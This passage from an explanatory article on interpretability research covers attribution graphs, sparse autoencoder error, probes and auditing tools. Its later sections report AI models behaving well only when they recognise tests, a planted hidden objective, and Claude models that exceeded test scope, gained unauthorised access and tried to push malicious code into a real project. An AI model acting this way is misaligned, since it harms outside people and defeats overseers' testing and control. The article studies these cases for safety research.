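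These graphs use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so a feature's influence through an MLP layer is no longer a simple sum. The method also explains each token's score separately, although attention depends on how the scores compare. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because something lowered the scores of the other names. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model with sparse parts. It recovered a circuit for this kind of repetition, but the model was too limited to show much else.

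### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds the same kind of graph for open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library. Later that year, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published a joint report, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. By then, people had generated over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

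According to the joint report, the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. Most involved small models, whose behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

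### Does the real model work the same way?

Ameisen and colleagues tested how faithful the graphs are to the original model by removing features from that model and measuring how other features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the strengths of influence in the graph, so the graph is a useful guide to which features influence which others.

They also made the same small change in the original model and the rewritten one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph therefore shows a feature's immediate effects more reliably than a long chain of effects.

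*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an independent study from 2026, found a cause of such errors using a toy model that computes logical functions in a known series of steps. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

For example, suppose one MLP layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". An accurate transcoder needs two active features. But a cross-layer feature that detects "Dallas" can write "Texas" at the first layer and "Austin" at the second. This reproduces both layers' outputs perfectly with only one active feature, and the graph shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin. If someone changes "Texas" to "California" between the layers, the original model outputs "Sacramento", while the transcoder version still outputs "Austin".

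This flaw tends to hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it doesn't undermine the finding that Haiku uses a Texas step. But it casts doubt on the shortcut, because the transcoder could have created the direct connections from Dallas to Austin by skipping a step. The study also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggested very different circuits for the same behaviour.

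Ordinary transcoders avoid this shortcut because each feature writes to only one layer, but their graphs are longer and less complete. Training a transcoder to match the model's final output does not necessarily help. In the joint report, such training reduced the divergence between GPT-2's predictions and those of its transcoder version from 0.33 to 0.20, but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

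*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also distinguishes how well a transcoder copies each layer's output from how well it can substitute for the whole model. It reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which is another reason to trace circuits through the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did.

### Explaining a graph and explaining a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate attribution graph would not explain a model's computation. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them. A full explanation would be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the model, but nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone.

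For example, suppose a feature with activation 2 contributes 6 units to a later one. The later feature might always receive three times the earlier one's activation, or it might receive that activation multiplied by a second quantity that was 3 on this prompt. The graph is the same in both cases. But if the activation is still 2 on the next prompt and the second quantity is 0, the first rule predicts a contribution of 6 and the second predicts none. Attention creates this uncertainty because the strength of a connection between tokens depends on an attention pattern that is held fixed in the graph.

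Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the graphs they built from pieces of the weights have the same limitation, but object that a transcoder's internal structure may differ from the network's.

The joint report had already acknowledged much of this in 2025. It calls the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. It also says that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as the small networks do in modular addition. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show separate lookup features for different combinations of digits. A table of answers for 100 digit pairs could be correct without showing the single rule that produces them.

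The argument applies less fully to the transcoder itself. Researchers can run the transcoder version on any prompt as a complete model, without error terms and with attention running normally. The 50 percent match in the 18-layer model measures how well this version substitutes for the original, but even a better match would not show that it used the same steps.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. They calculated the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible addition problems with two numbers below 100. Most of these connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. When the researchers did not restrict the features to arithmetic, interference weights obscured many of the meaningful connections. Emphasizing pairs of features that are often active together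 made the results easier to read, but it also highlighted some connections whose actual weights were extremely small.

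## How much computation has no explanation

Estimates of how much researchers understand about language models range from less than 0.01 percent to about 90 percent. Each figure is a share of something different, so they don't contradict one another.

| What the figure counts | Out of | Figure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that a dictionary reproduces | All the variation in one layer's activations | At least 65% | Claude 3 Sonnet |
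| Performance left after inserting a reconstruction, expressed as compute | The compute used in pretraining | About 10% | GPT-4 |
| Neuron poles with one main job | The poles in an audit | About 90% | Qwen3-32B |
| Prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | The prompts the researchers tried | About 25% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Workings that researchers understand | All of a model's workings | Under 0.01% | The best current models |

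These measures can't be combined into one total because there is no fixed way to convert between them, such as from variance to performance. For example, the J-space holds at most 10 percent of the variance in a Claude model's activations, yet swapping concepts within it redirected most of the answers in one experiment.

### Keeping 90 percent of the variance and 10 percent of the compute

Suppose a layer stores two independent signals, A and B. A is always +3 or −3 and B is always +1 or −1, so their variances are 9 and 1. On 35 percent of tokens, the model relies on B to choose between two words that would otherwise be equally likely. A reconstruction that keeps A but drops B raises the loss by 0.69 nats on those tokens, or 0.24 nats averaged over all tokens.

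Suppose also that the original model has a loss of 2 nats, and that the loss rises to 10 nats if a researcher sets the whole layer's activations to zero. As in the earlier example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss 12 percent higher. The same reconstruction then gets three very different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 9 / (9 + 1) | 90% |
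| Loss recovered, compared with zeroing the layer | (10 − 2.24) / (10 − 2) | 97% |
| Pretraining compute recovered | A loss of 2.24 matches a model trained with a tenth of the compute | 10% |

The last score is so low because most of the compute goes into small improvements late in training, and without them the loss is only slightly higher.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model's layers. When they replaced the stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 percent as much compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the stream to zero. Zeroing the stream does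 so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison, so the researchers preferred to report compute.

The 10 percent figure is now out of date. The reconstruction replaced the stream at only one point in GPT-4, and the layers before and after it ran normally, so the figure doesn't mean that researchers understood a tenth of the model. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the dictionary could describe the model's state at that point, not how the model had computed that state or what it did next. Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, without revealing any structure.

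The closest comparison since then is VPD. With it, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered at most 27 percent of the compute from the selected pieces. VPD covered every layer, including attention, but the model was far smaller than GPT-4, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the field has made progress.

In the forum debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant complained that current work fails to explain much of models' performance. Another pointed to recognisable parts, such as a neuron for French, as evidence that models are not a complete mess. Both could be right. In the example above, a researcher who had found and labelled A could fairly say that the layer contained meaningful structure, but could not yet explain what most of the training had achieved.

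### Requiring the parts to have explanations

A reconstruction can score well even if nobody knows what its parts mean. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small that measures how well the model performs with only the parts that someone can explain. A program described each dictionary entry with short word patterns, some containing wildcards. The researchers used the patterns to predict how active each entry would be, rebuilt the residual stream from those predictions, and ran the rest of the model on the result.

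The explanations captured more of GPT-2's performance than an account based only on pairs of adjacent tokens would have. That is a weak baseline, though word patterns are also a very limited kind of explanation. For one entry, the patterns were right 97 percent of the time when they predicted activity, but they found only 56 percent of the places where the entry was active. For another, they were right 6 percent of the time and found 5 percent of the active places. Both entries had an "explanation", so a count of explained entries would depend on how well the researcher required an explanation to predict activity.

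The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better, undoing 73 percent of the reversible damage from ablating a neuron. But that figure is for one neuron at a time. If every neuron were replaced at once with a prediction, the errors would accumulate, as they did in the test on GPT-2.

### Why larger dictionaries did not remove the error

If a dictionary is incomplete, the obvious remedy is a larger one. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders that relates the unexplained share of the variance to the number of entries, n, and the number active at once, k:

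unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n, so adding entries can't reduce it. With 128 entries active at once, the formula gives:

| Dictionary entries | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 34% |
| 1.05 million | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 23% |
| Unlimited | 18% |

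The last row extrapolates far beyond anything the researchers trained, so the exact floor is uncertain. They had not been sure there would be a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. One possible reason for a floor is that part of the activations is unstructured noise, which no dictionary could compress. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

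Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this leftover error directly. If x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction, the error is e = x − x̂. They looked for the matrix M that best predicts the error from the activation, which splits it into two parts:

e = Mx + remainder.

When a dictionary is missing a feature, a matrix can predict the resulting error from the activation. For example, if the activation is (2, 0, 5) and the dictionary has no entry for the third direction, the error is (0, 0, 5). A matrix that copies the third coordinate and drops the others will predict this error on every input. No matrix can predict the error caused by a threshold, because that error disappears as the signal gets stronger. If an entry is set to zero for any strength below 1, a strength of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.8, while a strength of 3 leaves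 none.

In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, about half of the error was predictable, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. Larger dictionaries tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

As the dictionaries grew, with the number of active entries held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers the remainder stayed roughly constant. Suppose, for example, that a larger dictionary cuts the unexplained variance from 30 to 20 percent while the remainder stays at 12. The predictable part falls from 18 points to 8, and further growth can remove at most those 8. In some other layers the remainder fell slightly, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure of the trend.

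Omitting the remainder makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. It is less clear whether the remainder is fundamentally different from the predictable part. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the predictable part, and the labels for the first autoencoder's entries scored about five percentage points lower. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

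Two attempts to reduce the error had limited success. The first, a better procedure for choosing which entries to use, reduced the total error slightly but left the remainder almost unchanged, so the encoder is probably not the main problem. The second used reconstructions from earlier parts of the model, which predicted at most about 10 percent of the total error.

An error can also be predictable without being explained. In Gemma 2 2B, M has 5.3 million entries, none of which has a label.

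### Features too rare for the dictionary

Some of what a dictionary misses hardly affects these measures. According to Engels and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found that how often a particular city, animal or chemical element occurs in text predicts whether a dictionary learns a feature for it.

This happens because the training objective is to reduce average error. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens, and leaving it out causes an error of 1 each time. An entry for it would reduce the average error by 0.0000001. If the same entry instead refined a feature that appears once in every thousand tokens, and saved only 0.01 each time, it would reduce the average error by 0.00001, which is 100 times as much. Training therefore favours splitting "dog" into breeds over learning the rare concept.

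A dictionary can contain a small share of a model's concepts and still cover most of their occurrences. Suppose a model represents a billion concepts, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. A dictionary of the 16 million most common concepts would contain only 1.6 percent of them but cover 81 percent of their occurrences. Doubling its size would add just three percentage points of coverage.

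*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised autoencoders for rare concepts. These should help someone who already knows which subject to examine. They are less useful for finding a behaviour that nobody suspects, such as a response to a secret keyword, because there is no obvious text to train them on.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features take more than one number to describe, such as the circle that represents the days of the week. Engels and colleagues also cite "onion-like" features, found in small recurrent networks, that can't be described by any set of directions.

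Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. Two coordinates describe every time exactly. If a dictionary instead spaces its entries evenly around the circle and activates only the nearest one, it can still come close:

| Entries around the circle | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

With 24 entries, the dictionary would explain over 99 percent of the variance, and each entry could have an accurate label, such as "around three in the afternoon". This would be an excellent result by the usual measures. But the labels wouldn't show that the times form a circle, or that adding six hours is a quarter turn. If the model calculates with times by rotating a point around this circle, the dictionary doesn't explain that computation.

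Covering a curved shape this way also uses dictionary entries that could have represented rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how such shapes affect dictionary scaling.

### The missing attention layers

The 90 percent figure for neurons covers only MLP layers, and a dictionary for the residual stream describes the information attention has moved there without explaining how that information was selected. In each layer of a conventional transformer with a residual stream d numbers wide, the attention matrices contain 4d² weights and the MLP matrices contain 8d². A perfect account of every neuron would therefore leave out a third of the weights in these layers.

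A share of the weights is only a rough guide to importance, and it may understate the problem here, because nearly all the known steps in the indirect object circuit take place in attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues say that researchers have found it hard to apply the same activation-based methods to both attention and MLP layers. Splitting the weights avoids this difficulty but has not yet produced a full account of attention in a large model.

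### What "less than 0.01 percent" could mean

Jacob Hilton's estimate is the lowest of these figures and the hardest to check, because *Media Monitor* gives no unit or calculation for it. It is best read as an expert's judgement of scale. Several units would give a number that low, even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

One such unit is the connection between two neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 possible pairs. If researchers have described 90 percent of the neurons but worked out how only 45 pairs interact, they have explained 0.009 percent of the pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and therefore about 105 billion pairs. Explaining every pair in its 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement would cover 0.00002 percent of them. These percentages understate how much has been explained, since many pairs have no meaningful connection and need no explanation, but nobody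 knows how many can safely be ignored.

Another possible unit is information. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. It argues that people probably can't compress a model's behaviour that far.

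Length is a poor measure of understanding, however. In the modular addition network, ten waves reproduce a matrix of 57,856 entries almost exactly, because the matrix follows a simple rule. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in one person's memory. Programmers can maintain software that is too long for anyone to remember, because they can look up the part they need. The essay's argument is stronger for facts a model has memorised, since no short rule can produce a list of unrelated facts.

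A third standard is whether researchers can predict what a model will do in cases they have never seen. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) gives his own view of what Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is aiming for. It hopes to use structure found in a model during training to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, even if no test has produced such a failure. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it.

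By that standard, good labels for most neurons might count for almost nothing, because a label describes a neuron's typical behaviour and the failure could depend on a rare combination of neurons. It is unclear whether Hilton had this standard in mind, but his figure is not a measurement in either case, and nobody could use it to track progress.

The popular claim that researchers understand "less than 5 percent" of how language models work matches none of the measurements described here, and without a unit it is only a guess.

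## From finding a feature to explaining a behaviour

People usually want to know why a model did one particular thing. Answering that doesn't require explaining the whole network, but it takes more than labelling a feature. Suppose an assistant refuses to say how to store bleach, and a researcher finds that a feature labelled "poison" is active. That locates some relevant information. The claim that this feature causes the refusal is an explanation, and anyone can check its consequences. The assistant should refuse new questions that activate the feature, such as one about rat poison. It should answer the bleach question if the researcher suppresses the feature or the user rewords the question so that the feature stays off. It should also answer other questions about cleaning. If it refuses those too, it may be avoiding the whole subject.

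### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a technique called causal tracing. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer brought the answer back, that layer seemed to hold the fact. They could also change a fact by editing the weights of a single MLP layer, which they chose partly from the tracing results.

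Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited each fact at several layers. The strength of a layer's tracing result was almost unrelated to the success of an edit there. Some layers were better places to edit almost any fact. Tracing results explained at most about 3 percent of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained, even when the researchers redefined the editing task to resemble tracing more closely.

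The residual stream may explain why this can happen. Suppose layer 6 stores the fact by adding 4 logits to "Seattle", and a researcher edits layer 15 to add 7 logits to "Paris" whenever the stream represents the Space Needle. If these are the only two candidates, the model now answers "Paris" with a probability of 95 percent. The edit works even though layer 15 never stored the fact and layer 6 still does.

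That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove knowledge from a model. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had used "unlearning" methods to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They compared each model's neurons with those of its original version and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning that generalized beyond the training text seemed to work like a backdoor, a special response set off by a trigger. A low score on a cybersecurity test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

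Developers may be able to avoid this by deciding in advance where the model will store the knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which researchers confined dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters during training, so that developers could easily remove it afterwards. The method doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Even when changing a feature has the intended effect, it may have others that the feature's label doesn't describe. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features that mediate refusal. This made the model better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) but worsened its general capabilities. The label "refusal" correctly described what the features did to harmful requests, but not how amplifying them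 would affect other tasks.

### When simpler tools do better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a feature that really represented harmful intent should work on any harmful request.

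In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on different kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. The best single entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did much worse. A combination of about 20 entries fitted the training prompts well but did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do better. Training an autoencoder specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap.

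The probe's success suggests that the model's activations contain information about harmful intent that is easy to read along a direction, but the dictionary didn't isolate it well. A probe can also use the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The team's tests of autoencoders for unlearning were similarly disappointing.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of methods for detecting and steering concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. A simple difference of average activations, like the one that produced the refusal direction, gave some of the best results for detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

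In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says autoencoders perform worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But he considers autoencoders "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on and need ideas. A probe can't help in that case because it needs labelled examples of a known concept.

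Shone and Dunlap's tests of neurons fit this pattern. They used no labelled examples, choosing neurons by looking at the passages that activated them, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons could be useful when a new kind of harmful text appears, before anyone has collected examples of it.

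A method can also be very useful even if it explains very little. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted this difference from its activations while the tests ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8 percent of cases.

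This is good evidence that the zero was misleading. The 8 percent is harder to interpret, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and steering may have changed other things too. It doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. The researchers also didn't need to know how the model recognises a test, or how that recognition changes its behaviour.

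### Why Haiku gave the wrong answer

In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published preliminary results that come much closer to explaining a behaviour. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1 percent).

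That score is close to chance. If the model had always identified the right answer and then given a wrong one, it would have scored close to zero. But it could still have been doing this on about half the questions, so the researchers examined the model's internals.

The researchers considered three possibilities, the first being that the hint changes which answer the model treats as factually correct. Earlier work on attention had found a feature that is active on correct options, and the researchers used it as a stand-in for what the model takes to be true. With the hint, this feature was weaker overall but still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 percent of cases. So information about which option was right was usually still present, assuming the feature's label is accurate.

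The attention heads that normally pick out the correct option often attended more to the wrong one, so the problem had to arise in the attention itself. If the model had selected the right answer as usual and a later layer had reversed the choice, these heads should still have attended more to the correct option.

The remaining possibility was that refusal interferes with the heads that select answers. One feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In those heads, it combines with features for harmful phrases to lower attention to those phrases. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and the "correct answer" features was negligible, although the researchers had thought the feature might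 act on them directly instead.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce a wrong answer. Let a head's attention score for an option be

score = c − rh,

where c is how well the option matches what the head normally looks for, r is the strength of "refuse and redirect", and h is how harmful the option seems. Suppose c is 4 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one. With the hint, r is 2, and h is 2 for the right option and 0.25 for the wrong one.

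| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Hint | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Hint, with r set to 0 | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Hint, with h raised to 2 on the wrong option | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| Hint, with h lowered to 0.25 on the right option | 3.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

The researchers tried all three interventions in Haiku. Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93 percent. Changing only that feature's contribution to the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the feature works through attention. Making the wrong option seem more harmful raised accuracy to 81 percent, which would be hard to predict without knowing the mechanism.

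Making the right option seem less harmful did not reliably help, although the simple formula predicts that it should. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so turning one down leaves the rest in place. The part of the activations their dictionary missed also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways they had not worked out. The explanation therefore covers how the model refuses better than how it detects harm.

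It also applies to some cases beyond these questions. When the researchers searched for other features that interact with "refuse and redirect" in the same way, they found one for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku usually responds to such messages by referring the user to a doctor. They found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. But people already knew that models respond in these ways, so these cases are weaker evidence than predicting a behaviour nobody had seen would be.

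The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku reasons strategically about how to withhold an answer. They found something that looks more like two signals competing inside the same heads, with the result often slightly favouring the wrong option. They don't know how the mechanism arose. The base model, the version before training as an assistant, still answered every question correctly when given the hint. The later training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

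### Searching for behaviours that researchers planted

The study of Haiku began with a known behaviour, but an auditor often has to find out whether there is anything to explain. Researchers test this kind of search by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The successful teams used several tools, including sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The result shows that access matters, but not how much the teams needed the model's internals,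 since searching the training data could reveal a great deal by itself. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They gave their natural language autoencoders to AI agents and asked them to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data. Many of the statements the autoencoders produce are false, but an agent can test each one by questioning the model.

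Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in its base version. They tested three kinds of alteration: backdoors; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The additional training mostly seems to have reused the neurons' existing functions, so descriptions from the original model remained useful.

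Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. A researcher who adds a backdoor usually starts from an ordinary model and changes little else, so the neurons that differ most between the two models are likely to be relevant. The full training of a commercial assistant changes many things at once, nearly all of them intended. An auditor can study 50 substantially changed neurons one by one, but if 100,000 have changed, the comparison no longer narrows the search. The auditor in these tests also knows that there is something to find. Including some unaltered models would show how often the same tools lead auditors to report a planted behaviour that isn't there.

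### Investigating real incidents

Researchers have also had to explain misbehaviour that nobody had planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

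Anthropic found these incidents by searching text. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three but missed some tests that also had internet access. After finding a fourth, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching for addresses and then carefully reading the flagged transcripts is a strong baseline for detecting this kind of behaviour, because an intrusion leaves traces in the commands a model writes.

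Text is less helpful for explaining why a model acted as it did. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A transcript can show that this evidence was available and that the model went ahead. It may not show whether the model failed to notice the evidence, noticed and dismissed it, or recognised that its surroundings were real and carried on.

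A separate incident in July 2026 raised the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

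Faulty test instructions partly explain the behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for some challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. Researchers can find this contradiction without examining the model's activations, but it doesn't explain why the model broke the rules instead of stopping.

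AISI (2026) replayed the scenario with changes and found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said, correctly, that attacking would be harmful, but this judgement did not reliably control its actions. A probe that detected this knowledge in the model's activations might therefore be accurate and still fail to predict an attack. XenoSpectrum adds that the model attacked less often when it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped an attack once it had begun.

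Newer Claude models attacked much less often, and the two organisations disagree about how reassuring this is. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Researchers could separate these explanations by suppressing any features that represent being tested, then running the scenario again. If attacks rose to the rate seen in older models, while suppressing other features equally strongly had no effect, that would support AISI's concern. If the rate stayed low, the case for better training would be stronger, provided that the suppression had worked. Researchers would also have to check that they had not merely suppressed a feature for artificial-looking prompts, an objection that Šekrst and Geld raise to similar interpretations.

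Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put considerable effort into these investigations because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation drove its decisions. In the clearest example of finding a cause this way, a much milder case, researchers used Claude Opus 4.6's internals to trace its replies in Russian to faulty training data. No comparable training data explains the cybersecurity incidents, so the account of the models' motives remains more a matter of judgement.

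### Whether to keep trying to explain everything

Google DeepMind's team spent months improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, but didn't know how much a given improvement mattered, because no one could say how much error was acceptable. In December 2025 it concluded that it should start from a goal, such as making a model behave as though nobody is testing it. It now picks a measurable task that would show progress towards the goal, then tries the simplest method first. The team still does exploratory research, but Nanda advises stopping after about two weeks to look for an objective test of any findings.

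*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field's useful results so far came from a very incomplete understanding of networks, and that a near-complete account still seems far out of reach. It accepts that complete reverse-engineering might work with enough time and investment, and does not say that others should stop attempting it.

Anthropic's team changed course a year later, for partly different reasons. Lindsey reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help within six to 18 months. He particularly stresses that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes is the easiest way to supervise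 it, and has often been good enough. If models do more of their reasoning internally, tools that now work less well than reading could become necessary even if they don't improve.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team is also studying how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, because efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed it only in narrow contexts. The Haiku study left open why training produced the mechanism, and this work is closer to that question.

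Critics of the pragmatic approach think it selects for the wrong results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to beat methods that skip it, so the research that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. The Haiku study is the kind of research that could be lost. It is pointless as a way to restore the model's accuracy, because deleting the hint from the prompt works better, but it is valuable because it ruled out two plausible explanations and supported a third.

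One commenter on DeepMind's post made the related objection that nobody could have foreseen the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Historical examples can't settle this, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. DeepMind's experience with autoencoders is more relevant, and it supports having an outside test. Passing that test doesn't have to mean outperforming a classifier, and could instead mean making a correct prediction about the model.

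Cammarata makes the most optimistic case for continuing with full reverse-engineering. If neurons are already meaningful, researchers don't have to train a second network and then work out whether its parts correspond to anything in the first. They can study the neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a scale that people could not manage. The work would take far fewer resources, but researchers would still have to explain how the neurons act together.

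The argument for a complete account of a model's computation is strongest when someone wants assurance that the model has no hidden tendency to deceive. Tests can reveal such a tendency but can't rule it out. Nanda calls the need for this assurance a narrow reason for doing interpretability. A partial account would provide little assurance, because one that covered 99 percent of the computation could still omit the mechanism behind the deception.
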